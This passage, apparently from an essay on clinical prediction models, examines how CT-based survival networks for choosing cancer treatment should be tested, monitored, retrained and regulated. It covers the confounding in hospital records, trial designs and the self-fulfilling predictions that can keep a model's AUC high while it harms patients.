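None of these studies reports a significant, prespecified interaction between treatment and the score a network computes from a pre-treatment CT scan. Methods for learning such interactions exist. *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024) explores networks that learn predictive features directly from pre-treatment images. However, few trials have enough patients and stored scans.

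### Trial patients and clinic patients

A model that does well in a trial may still fail in ordinary practice, because trials have strict entry rules. Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026) found large differences between the two settings in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*. They trained a model on clinical variables, without scans, from five European hospitals and tested it on the MR CLEAN patients. To make the groups more similar, they kept only the 1,275 hospital patients whose strokes were severe enough for the trial.

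| | Trial, thrombectomy | Trial, usual care | Hospitals, thrombectomy | Hospitals, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 65 | 65 | 72 | 76 |
| Median stroke severity (higher is worse) | 17 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Good outcome at three months | 32.6% | 19.1% | 47.6% | 39.6% |

Randomisation made the two trial groups nearly identical, while in the hospitals doctors gave thrombectomy to younger patients with more severe strokes. Among all 1,803 hospital patients, including those with mild strokes, good outcomes were less common after thrombectomy (52.6%) than without it (60.7%), so a direct comparison would make an effective treatment look harmful.

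The model predicted an average benefit of 10.8 points for the trial patients, and the trial had found 13.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 21.9. This agreement is a success for a model trained on hospital records, but the test is weak because the raw difference of 8 points between the hospital groups in the table also falls within that interval.

The predicted outcomes were much too optimistic. The model put the chance of a good outcome at 38.3% with usual care and 49.1% with thrombectomy, when the true figures were 19.1% and 32.6%. The paper calls this slightly over-optimistic, but the first prediction is double the true figure. These predictions would have badly misinformed a patient about her chance of recovery, although the two errors largely cancelled when the team subtracted one prediction from the other to estimate the benefit of thrombectomy.

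### Taking the effect from trials and the prognosis from records

Trials measure a treatment's average effect well but contain few patients, while effects estimated from the larger hospital archives are biased. Researchers often combine the two by training a network on hospital records to predict each patient's outcome without the treatment, then applying the relative effect measured in a trial.

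In MR CLEAN, thrombectomy multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 2.05. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

| Predicted chance without thrombectomy | Odds | Odds × 2.05 | Chance with thrombectomy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% | 5 points |
| 19.1% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 32.6% | 13.5 points |
| 38.3% | 0.62 | 1.27 | 56.0% | 17.7 points |
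| 80% | 4.00 | 8.20 | 89% | 9 points |

The scan affects only the first column. This suits CT networks because prognosis is the task for which hospitals have enough data, and because doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment can't bias a treatment effect taken from a trial.

The prognosis can still be biased, because few hospitals leave patients untreated at random and the records of untreated patients therefore describe an unusual group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that specialised methods can sometimes estimate the untreated risk quite accurately even from confounded records. The network must also be well calibrated. The second and third rows of the table use the true and predicted averages for usual care from the 2026 stroke study. Starting from the predicted average instead of the true one, the same trial result gives a gain of 17.7 points instead of 13.5.

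The compromise also requires the treatment's relative effect to be the same in the clinic as in the trial, and for every patient. Like any method based on baseline risk, it can identify patients who would gain enough from a treatment to justify its risks and cost, but not those who would do better with a different one.

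## Trials and monitoring of models in clinical use

Doctors may ignore a model's advice, follow it for only some patients, or change something else because of it. Researchers have to run the model in ordinary care to learn what doctors do and how their patients then fare.

### Silent running

Hospitals usually begin with *silent running*, or shadow mode, in which the computer stores the model's prediction for each new scan but nobody treating the patient sees it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a run in Britain's National Health Service. Staff reviewed the outputs afterwards and used them to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

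Silent running exposes practical faults that tests on old records can miss. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, cite a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its accuracy fell in silent running because the new infants differed in age, the proportion of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images were in a different format. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds a stress test on difficult images, such as those with severe streaks from metal implants, before doctors see any output.

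A biased model can still pass, because doctors go on choosing treatments as before.

A silent run also shows how often the model's advice differs from the doctors' plans, if the doctors record each plan at the time. The fit-and-frail model would recommend surgery for all 1,000 patients, while the doctors chose radiotherapy for 500, most of them frail. Surgeons would probably want to know why the model recommended operating on those 500.

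The rate of disagreement also determines how large a trial must be. Suppose the advice differs from the plan in 20% of patients, doctors follow it in half of those cases, and each change of treatment raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The average gain over all patients is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 percentage point. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, assuming 65% survive without the model.

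| Patients in the trial | Advice followed when it differs | Average gain | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | half the time | 1 point | 71,000 |
| Everyone | always | 2 points | 17,600 |
| Only those whose plan differs from the advice | half the time | 5 points | 2,750 |

A trial of the model needs far fewer patients if it includes only those whose treatment might change. Doctors would write down a plan for every patient, and the model would run with its advice hidden from them. In the cases where the advice differs from the plan, a computer would show the advice to the doctors in a randomly chosen half.

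### Randomising clinics or patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a *cluster randomised trial* the ultimate test of a model meant to guide treatment. Researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians to work with or without the model, then compare outcomes for all the patients treated by each set of clinicians.

Trials often randomize clinics rather than patients because doctors learn from the model's advice. A surgeon who has seen the model advise against operating on ten patients with wasted muscle may start to look for wasted muscle in patients whose advice is hidden. In cancer care, the same specialists often discuss every patient at one meeting, which makes it hard to keep the advice from influencing decisions about the patients for whom it is hidden. If those patients get half of the model's effect, the measured difference is also halved, and the trial needs four times as many patients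 to detect it.

Randomising clinics has a cost too, because patients at one clinic tend to fare alike. If $m$ is the number of patients per clinic and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 clinics of 100 patients each and $\rho = 0.02$, the factor is 2.98, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 randomised individually. Adding clinics helps much more than recruiting more patients at each one, since 500 per clinic would raise the 670 only to about 910.

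In this example, randomising clinics multiplies the number of patients needed by 3. If half of the effect would leak to the comparison patients when individual patients are randomised, that design multiplies the number by 4, so randomising clinics is better. If only a fifth would leak, the factor is about 1.6, and randomising individual patients needs fewer patients.

### What a trial of access can show

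A trial that finds no difference in survival might have tested a model that gave bad advice, good advice that doctors ignored, or advice that matched what they were already doing. Researchers therefore need to record, as well as survival, the treatments and side effects patients had and how often doctors followed the advice when it differed from their plan.

Side effects can also affect whether using the model is better for patients. Suppose survival is 1 percentage point lower in clinics that use the model, but the rate of serious side effects is 15 percentage points lower. Only some patients would accept that trade-off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest asking patients how they weigh survival against discomfort and including their answers in the analysis.

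Even a clear trial result describes only the overall effect of showing a particular model's output to particular doctors in a particular way. It does not show that each prediction is right. An average survival gain of 2 percentage points could come from advice that raises survival by 6 points in half of patients and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The gain could also have little to do with the predictions, for instance if a warning on the screen led doctors to see patients sooner.

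In clinics that had the model, doctors still chose each patient's treatment, so comparing patients whose doctors followed its advice with those whose doctors did not reintroduces the bias found in hospital records. Checking the predictions themselves requires trials that randomise the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect many accurate models to fail in cluster trials, but they accept that a team could build an ordinary prognosis model and test it where such a trial is cheap. Where trials are costly or raise ethical problems, they recommend starting with predictions under intervention, because the effects of using them are easier to foresee. This approach looks far more sensible for choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, since a trial would have to measure survival over years.

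### Trials so far

As of late 2026, no randomised trial appears to have reported whether using a CT survival network to choose between cancer treatments improves outcomes. *AI-Assisted Chemotherapy Regimen Selection and Its Effects on Clinical Outcomes* reviewed 15 studies of AI for choosing or adjusting chemotherapy. Most were retrospective, and many compared patients whose treatment was "consistent" with the AI's advice to patients whose treatment was not, which can make worthless advice look beneficial.

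The closest completed trial to CT survival prediction tested a network that predicts death from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), doctors received alerts about hospital patients with a high predicted risk of dying. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, reports that among the trial's 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio for death was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90).

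This trial is strong evidence that a prognosis can save lives when it prompts doctors to reassess a patient in danger. It was also unusual, because none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main aim, as Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving*.

The trial randomised patients rather than its 39 doctors, so each doctor could treat patients from both groups. The trial understated the benefit if doctors learned from the alerts to spot danger in the control group, and overstated it if the alerts drew their attention away from that group.

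A similar ECG trial shows why treatment choices matter. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software for finding weak hearts. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients with the software and 17.3% without it, and death rates were also similar (4.3% and 4.5%). Since the software did not lead to more ultrasounds, the result provides little evidence about whether finding more weak hearts would help.

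Most of the trial evidence for CT concerns calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease visible on many chest scans taken for other reasons. Mass General Brigham (2026) reported the first results of the AI INFORM trial, in which software measured the calcium and the hospital chose at random whether to notify each patient's doctor.

| | Doctor notified (325 patients) | Usual care (335 patients) |
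|---|---|---|
| Started or increased lipid-lowering drugs within 6 months | 42.5% | 10.1% |
| The same within 12 months | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Average change in LDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | −17 | −4 |
| Deaths from any cause | 9 | 2 |

The notifications clearly changed treatment. The difference in deaths (p = 0.035) is probably due to chance, because few patients died, the poster compares the groups on more than 15 measures, and 5 of the 9 deaths were not cardiovascular. Still, the poster's conclusions omit the deaths, and the full trial should report them prominently. The software's maker helped to fund the study. According to Tundra Space's *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, the full trial is due to enrol 1,500 patients at several centres and finish in December 2027.

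AI INFORM could use prescriptions as its main outcome because earlier trials had shown that statins prevent heart attacks. A model that recommended surgery over radiotherapy would lack such evidence, so a trial of it would have to measure survival.

Changing who gets treated may also make less difference than expected. The CorCal Outcomes trial randomly assigned 5,772 people to statin advice based on either a CT calcium score, a simple measurement that doesn't need a neural network, or an equation using ordinary risk factors. ESC's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) reports that over about four years, 2.7% of each group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed a blocked artery reopened. The hazard ratio was 0.99, but the interval, from 0.71 to 1.38, was too wide to show that the calcium score was at least as good as the equation.

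Statins were recommended more than three times as often in the equation group as in the calcium group, but only 23% of those advised to take them kept doing so, compared with 62% in the calcium group. If doctors had recommended statins to 300 people in the equation group and 100 in the calcium group, about 69 and 62 people would have stayed on them. The two policies may therefore have put similar numbers of people on the drug, despite their very different recommendation rates.

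An even larger trial is planned. According to a registry entry copied by Veeva, it will have 40,000 participants, and a notice with a picture of the calcium on the patient's scan will go to patients as well as clinicians.

In cancer care, the trials under way test a variety of designs:

| Study | What guides treatment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RAIRI, about 651 people with cancer of the upper throat | A risk model that identifies patients who might skip further treatment | Randomised, against standard further treatment |
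| HEAT, soft tissue sarcoma | Imaging features and gene activity, used to raise the radiation dose in parts of the tumour | One group, against a past response rate of 7.9% |
| I3LUNG, lung cancer | AI tools for immunotherapy decisions | Prospective data collection |

According to TrialX, RAIRI mainly tests whether model-guided care is "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin, for three-year survival without treatment failure. An average over all patients can hide harm to one group. If 40% of patients are low-risk and skipping treatment lowers their rate of survival without treatment failure by 10 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only 4 points. The planned comparison within the low-risk group therefore matters more than the overall result.

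*Habitat escalated adaptive therapy (HEAT)* describes a trial that aims to raise the share of tumours that respond well from 7.9% to 24%. The trial has no randomised comparison, so a better result could come partly from healthier patients or other improvements in care. According to CORDIS, the EU project I3LUNG has been recruiting patients for a prospective study since 2022. The study can provide better data for the project's models, but it does not test what happens when doctors use them.

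### A model that becomes more accurate by doing harm

Hospitals that cannot run a trial often introduce a model and monitor its accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper on self-fulfilling prophecies that a model can predict accurately even when its use harms patients.

Their main example is the tumour-growth model described earlier, in a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and now withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

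| Tumour growth | Alive at six months when all have radiotherapy | Alive when only the slow-growing group has it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 70 |
| Fast | 50 | 30 |
| All | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |

The model costs 20 lives. Its AUC, here the chance that it scores a random survivor above a random non-survivor, nevertheless rises. Before the change, there are 120 survivors and 80 non-survivors, or 9,600 possible pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, and a pair with the same growth rate counts as half:

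$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Before:}\quad & \frac{70 \times 50 + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 \times 30 + 50 \times 50)}{120 \times 80} = 0.60 \\
\text{After:}\quad & \frac{70 \times 70 + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 \times 30 + 30 \times 70)}{100 \times 100} = 0.70
\end{aligned}$$

The AUC rises because the gap between the groups has widened, from 20 points to 40.

The theorem covers a simple setting in which treatment and outcome are each yes or no, and the model uses one yes-or-no feature, here fast or slow growth. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated everyone or no one. They now treat only patients whose prediction falls on one side of a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models harm patients while their AUC stays level or rises. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC never falls.

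Since only one group's treatment changes, a rising AUC means either that the group with the better outlook improved or that the group with the worse outlook deteriorated. Someone who knows the old policy can tell which:

| Doctors now treat only patients with | Past care | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a good outlook | treat everyone | poor outlook, lose it | harm | benefit |
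| a good outlook | treat no one | good outlook, gain it | benefit | harm |
| a poor outlook | treat everyone | good outlook, lose it | benefit | harm |
| a poor outlook | treat no one | poor outlook, gain it | harm | benefit |

The last row shows the opposite case. Suppose nobody had radiotherapy at first, and 70% of the slow-growing group and 30% of the fast-growing group survived. If the model leads doctors to treat the fast-growing group, its survival rises to 50%, but the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, and 20 more patients would die than if it had kept the model.

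Van Amsterdam and colleagues repeated the calculation over a range of moderate treatment effects and still found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. In some of these cases, the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

### Where the table stops working

Real CT models use many features, and past care is rarely uniform. The table simplifies both, which affects how to interpret it, but the general warning does not depend on these simplifications.

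Suppose that half the patients with slow-growing tumours and half of those with fast-growing tumours used to have radiotherapy, and that doctors now give it to everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The two cases below differ only in how much radiotherapy helps patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, survival with and without radiotherapy | 75% and 65% | 80% and 50% |
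| Fast-growing, survival with and without radiotherapy | 50% and 30% | 50% and 30% |
| Overall survival, before → after | 55% → 52.5% | 52.5% → 55% |
| AUC, before → after | 0.65 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.75 |

The AUC rises in both cases, but overall survival falls in one and rises in the other. Nobody could tell which case is which from the AUC and the old treatment policy alone.

With a third group of patients, the table can be wrong even if past care was uniform. For example, suppose three equal groups have 80%, 60% and 40% survival when everyone is treated, and doctors then withdraw treatment from the lower two groups. Survival in the middle group falls to 30%, while the lowest group stays at 40% because the treatment never helped it. Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, but the AUC also falls, from 0.69 to 0.68, which would indicate benefit according to the first row of the table.

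Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such extensions to later work. They offer the table for retrospectively assessing a model that a hospital introduced without proper testing, and advise against relying on it for new models. For a CT network that gives a continuous score and that doctors follow only sometimes, it is safest not to treat a change in AUC as evidence of harm or benefit.

### A model that stays calibrated

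Checking the model's calibration would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived after the change.

The companion theorem shows that, in the same simple setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if its use leaves each group's chance of the outcome unchanged. Each group either keeps its old treatment or switches to one that gives it the same chance.

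The result holds much more widely for average survival. If a model is well calibrated, the average of its predictions equals the share of patients who survive. Suppose its predictions for 200 patients average 60%, so 120 survive. If next year's patients have the same mix of scans, their predictions also average 60%, and if the model is still well calibrated, 120 of every 200 survive again. This argument does not depend on the model using a single yes-or-no feature or on past policy being uniform. With many features, though, some patients' gains could cancel out others' losses.

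Such a model can be useful for treatment decisions if doctors want to avoid futile treatment, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not. In their example, radiotherapy does little for slow-growing tumours. If a model led doctors to withhold radiotherapy from patients with these tumours, survival would not change and the model would stay well calibrated, but the patients would avoid the side effects.

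A model can also lose calibration without causing harm. If it improves treatment decisions, patients may survive longer than it predicted, though a new drug could have the same effect.

### What to monitor

Hospitals should instead track treatment choices and patient outcomes, as both Joshi and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, in groups of patients chosen before the model goes into use. Treatment choices reveal a problem earlier than outcomes do. In the radiotherapy example, the share of patients with fast-growing tumours who get radiotherapy drops from 100% to zero within weeks, while the deaths take another six months to appear. Doctors could ask as soon as the share drops whether any trial supports the change.

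Monitoring survival catches large harms much sooner than small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 30%, a hospital needs about 90 patients from before the change and 90 from after. For a fall from 50% to 45%, it needs about 1,560 in each period, more than most cancer centres would see even over several years. Joshi and colleagues note that AI tools can provide faster feedback than drugs do, but that advantage largely disappears when the outcome is five-year survival.

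Comparing survival before and after a model is introduced also mixes the model's effect with everything else that changed. Suppose survival in the fast-growing group falls from 50% to 44% at hospitals that adopt the model, and from 50% to 48% at similar hospitals that don't. The model then probably lowered survival by 4 percentage points, not 6, provided the two sets of hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend. A health system that plans to introduce a model everywhere can make this comparison much fairer by choosing at random which clinics get it first.

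### Retraining on records the model has changed

When a model's predictions become less accurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent patients, but the model may have influenced how those patients were treated. Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*, because the prediction helps produce the data later used to judge it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model that was fair in training becomes unfair in use.

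In the radiotherapy example, retraining makes the mistake permanent. In the new records, 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, so the new model predicts 30%. The model is now well calibrated and has a higher AUC, and withholding radiotherapy looks even more justified. Each later round of retraining produces the same prediction.

Retraining a model can also undo the benefit of its alerts. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of death under ordinary care and 20% with extra care, and the model issues an alert when it predicts a risk above 30%.

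| Version | Predicted risk | Alert and extra care | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained before any alerts | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 2, trained on patients treated under version 1 | 20% | no | 40% |
| 3, trained on patients treated under version 2 | 40% | yes | 20% |

Version 2 repeats the error of the pneumonia model, which predicted low risk for patients who did well because they received intensive care, except that here version 1 had prompted the care. Mixing old and new records does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of records from before and after version 1 was introduced, the prediction would be 30%, which is wrong under either kind of care and just misses the threshold for an alert.

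*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness in models trained on pooled court records. Some give "zombie predictions", which overestimate the risk of rearrest because the records predate reforms that lowered it. The paper recommends modelling past decisions and interventions explicitly. In the alert example, a model of the risk *without extra care* would keep predicting 40% no matter how many patients the alerts had saved.

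Such a model needs records of who received extra care and whether an alert was shown. It also needs similar patients who did not receive the care, and a successful alert leaves fewer of them each year. The hospital could hide a random share of alerts to keep collecting these data, but this is hard to defend once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives. The hospital could then use the trial's result to estimate patients' risk without extra care. If extra care halves the risk of death and 20% of patients who receive it die, their risk without it would have been about 20% ÷ 0.5 = 40%.

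## Reporting standards and regulation

A hospital considering buying a CT model may check that the researchers followed a recognised checklist and that a regulator has approved the software. The muscle-wasting network from the invented hospital could probably meet both conditions. It predicts survival accurately but recommends surgery for every patient, although radiotherapy is better for all of them.

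### The cancer committee's checklist

The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) maintains a widely used system for staging cancers. Kattan, Hess and colleagues (2016) set out its conditions for endorsing a risk model in *American Joint Committee on Cancer acceptance criteria for inclusion of risk models*. A model has to pass all 16 criteria, 13 for inclusion and 3 for exclusion, according to The ASCO Post's *New AJCC Precision Medicine Guidelines Aimed at Improving Personalized Cancer Treatment Plans*.

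To meet the checklist's accuracy requirements, developers must define the patients, the predictors and when the prediction is made, and validate the model on outside data. Reviewers applied the checklist to 30 breast cancer tools and passed only two, according to slides from Arizona State University (2023).

Its requirements on treatment are much looser. Van Geloven and colleagues describe item 12 as allowing a model to include treatments as predictors or leave them out. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this permits both models that ignore treatment and models that use past treatment as an input without considering why doctors chose it. The muscle-wasting network is an example of the latter, while the tumour-growth model, which could lead doctors to withhold radiotherapy from the patients it helps most, ignores treatment.

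The two breast cancer tools that passed, Adjuvant! Online and PREDICT-Plus (unrelated to the New Zealand heart model), are safer than the checklist requires. Both take treatment effects from randomised trials and use patient records only for the prognosis. A developer who estimated these effects from the same records could also have passed item 12.

### TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI is a list of 27 items that researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that such models are mainly used to support clinical decisions, including whether to start treatment. Two of the items bear directly on these decisions. Researchers should describe the model's intended purpose and users (item 3b) and, if relevant, give details of "any treatments received, and how they were handled" (item 6c).

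The paper on the muscle-wasting network could satisfy both items by stating, accurately, that the network is meant to help specialists choose between surgery and radiotherapy and that it uses each patient's treatment as a predictor. Readers would still not learn that surgeons had chosen the fitter patients.

Item 20b also covers treatments, but it calls for patients' characteristics to be reported overall and for each data source, not for each treatment group. In the liver cancer study that compared surgery with chemoembolisation, readers could see how different the two groups were only because the researchers split the table of characteristics by treatment.

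Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality and does not prescribe how to build a model, so it would be unfair to expect it to stop a bad one. Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI have to explain how the model fits into care and why they chose their methods, but they don't have to connect the two. Joshi and colleagues recommend a modest addition, which is that researchers explain how the clinical use justifies the design and the tests. A team proposing a treatment model would then have to defend using a C-index as evidence for it.

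### PROBAST+AI

Reviewers who want to judge quality can use the companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Several would expose faults described in earlier sections.

| Fault | Question that could expose it |
|---|---|
| A lung surgery model uses lymph node counts that doctors learn only after the operation | Were the predictors available when doctors would use the model? |
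| An immunotherapy model leaves out patients who had only one course of treatment | Did the exclusions leave a representative group? |
| A liver cancer network's labels treat short follow-up as short survival | Did the analysis handle censored patients properly? |
| Slices from one scan are in both the training and test data | Did the researchers avoid data leakage? |
| Surgeons operated mainly on fit patients, and nobody recorded fitness | None |

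None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI mentions treatment, so a reviewer could correctly rate the muscle-wasting network's validation as having a "low risk of bias". Bias here means a systematic error in the estimate of a model's accuracy. In reviews of drug trials, the same phrase is about the estimated effect of a treatment. A doctor who knows it from those reviews could easily take the rating to mean that the network's comparison of surgery with radiotherapy is sound.

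Similarly, "comparator" means the other treatment in a drug trial but another prediction model when PROBAST+AI users define the purpose of their review.

Reviewers are most likely to catch the network's problem when they rate *applicability*, which is whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind. A reviewer who wrote down "choosing between surgery and radiotherapy" as the intended use could object that survival under past care is the wrong outcome for that purpose. But the reviewer would already have to know about the problem, because no question covers it.

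### Checklists for emulated trials and clinical studies

The TARGET statement (2025), a checklist for target trial emulations, addresses the problem much more directly, because researchers who follow it describe the emulation and state the assumptions needed to interpret the results causally. For the muscle-wasting network, they would have to list the confounders they adjusted for, and a lung surgeon would probably notice that fitness was missing. They could still publish the wrong estimate, since TARGET covers only what they report. It also applies only if they present their work as an emulated trial, which developers of prediction models rarely do.

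Two other reporting checklists cover studies in which doctors use the software. DECIDE-AI is for early clinical evaluation, including safety and how people work with the system, and CONSORT-AI is for reports of clinical trials. Joshi and colleagues say that both, unlike TRIPOD+AI, require researchers to explain their design and evaluation in relation to the software's clinical use.

A trial report can follow CONSORT-AI in full and still fail to reveal harm if the trial was too small. If doctors always followed the muscle-wasting network, five-year survival at the invented hospital would fall from 62.5% to 60%. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, even if it randomised patients individually. A trial with 1,000 patients would most likely find no significant difference.

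### The US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the law exempts it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA published the current version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

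A program must meet four conditions to be exempt from classification as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the first is that its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A network that takes a CT scan as input fails this condition whether it produces a prognosis or a treatment recommendation, so it is a device. The FDA guidance is not binding, but this condition comes from the statute. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that he expected the updated guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

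Models that do not process the scan may escape review. The law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* concludes that software is probably outside device regulation if it relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. A simple scoring chart that compares surgery with radiotherapy using a tumour size entered by a doctor could meet this description even if it was built from biased hospital records. The doctor could follow the arithmetic without learning how surgeons had selected the patients in those records.

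Two details of the guidance limit this route:

- Software for time-critical decisions cannot qualify, because doctors would have no time to review the basis for its advice. FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observes. Removing a clot during a stroke surely counts, while the choice of treatment for early lung cancer, which patients usually have weeks to make, probably does not.
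- Software may give a single recommendation in some cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will judge this. Early lung cancer has two accepted treatments, so a program that showed only surgery should not qualify.

The FDA reviews a device for the use its maker states. If a company says that its network estimates survival, the natural evidence is a test of the estimates' accuracy, and the muscle-wasting network would do well on it. Nothing then prevents a doctor from running the network once for each treatment and comparing the results. The company would need quite different evidence to claim that the network selects treatment.

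FDA has also endorsed the Good Machine Learning Practice principles, which cover representative data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring the performance of models in use. Joshi and colleagues want companies to plan updates around the effect on patients as well. Monitoring performance alone can miss harm to patients. The tumour-growth model's AUC, for example, rose as more patients died.

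### Europe and Britain

Under Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

A network that chooses between surgery and radiotherapy would be in at least class IIb, and there is a good case for class III. The maker of a class III device normally has to run a clinical investigation (a study in patients). This is a stricter requirement than a test on old records, but the study need not be randomised. The maker might therefore offer only a prospective test of accuracy, which the muscle-wasting network would pass.

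The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. Makers must examine their data for biases that could affect people's health. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. This directly addresses the retraining problem. The duty to examine data could cover bias from doctors' selection of patients, but the Act does not mention confounding, and an assessor might check only whether accuracy differs between men and women or between ethnic groups.

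The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works under 2002 regulations based on older EU rules. These regulations place much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own products compliant without outside review. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes. Until that happens, the same program could face a weaker check in Britain than in the EU.

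### CT software on the market

Some approved software predicts outcomes from CT. CaRi-Heart, from the Oxford company Caristo, has the CE mark that allows its sale in the EU. It measures signs of inflammation in the fat around the heart's arteries and estimates a patient's risk of dying from heart disease within eight years. The evidence for it comes mainly from studies that followed patients under ordinary care, which supports using it to predict risk but not to choose between drugs.

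No regulator in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to have authorised a CT network to choose between cancer treatments. A hospital that used an approved prognostic network to do so would be using it for a purpose the regulator had not reviewed.

### Stating the decision and the risk

Van Geloven and colleagues propose that developers state at the outset which treatment decision a model supports, exactly which risk it estimates, and how it handles people already on a treatment, people just starting it and people who start later. They want this added to TRIPOD and PROBAST, and they want developers to give the same information to the doctors who use the model. The PROBAST+AI team held its final meeting on the questions in October 2023, a few months before the proposal appeared.

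The table shows how such statements might look for two models that use the same scans.

| | Model for planning care | Model for choosing treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision supported | How often to see the patient; no choice of treatment | Surgery or radiotherapy, for people suited to both |
| Risk estimated | Death within five years under the care these hospitals gave from 2015 to 2020 | Death within five years if the patient has surgery, and if the same patient has radiotherapy |
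| Later cancer drugs | Whatever doctors usually gave | Whatever doctors usually give after each treatment |
| What a reviewer would check | Calibration in recent patients | Doctors' reasons for each choice, or data from a randomised trial |

The developers of the muscle-wasting network could truthfully make only the first statement. If they made the second, a reviewer would know to ask where they had recorded fitness. Such a statement commits the developers to a claim that others can test, though it cannot make a prediction correct.

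The main objection is the extra work. Van Geloven and colleagues concede that predictions under intervention need more data than ordinary ones, including every confounder, often measured repeatedly, and the dates when patients started and stopped treatment. Few archives of CT scans contain all this information. Joshi and colleagues likewise expect development to take longer and to require more complicated methods, as well as studies of how doctors respond to the software, though they think the resulting models will be more likely to succeed.

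Delaying a useful model can also lead to deaths. The ECG alerts described earlier reduced deaths using an ordinary prognosis, and patients would have lost that benefit if the developers had first had to estimate the effect of every possible treatment. The proposal would not have required those estimates, because the developers could have stated that the model helps doctors decide whom to reassess and that it estimates the risk of death under current care.

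Most of the burden is in estimating treatment effects, which only developers who want their model to guide treatment need to do. Writing the statement takes a paragraph. As van Geloven and colleagues also mention, developers who cannot get the extra data can instead offer the model for planning care and supporting patients, and leave treatment decisions out of its stated use.
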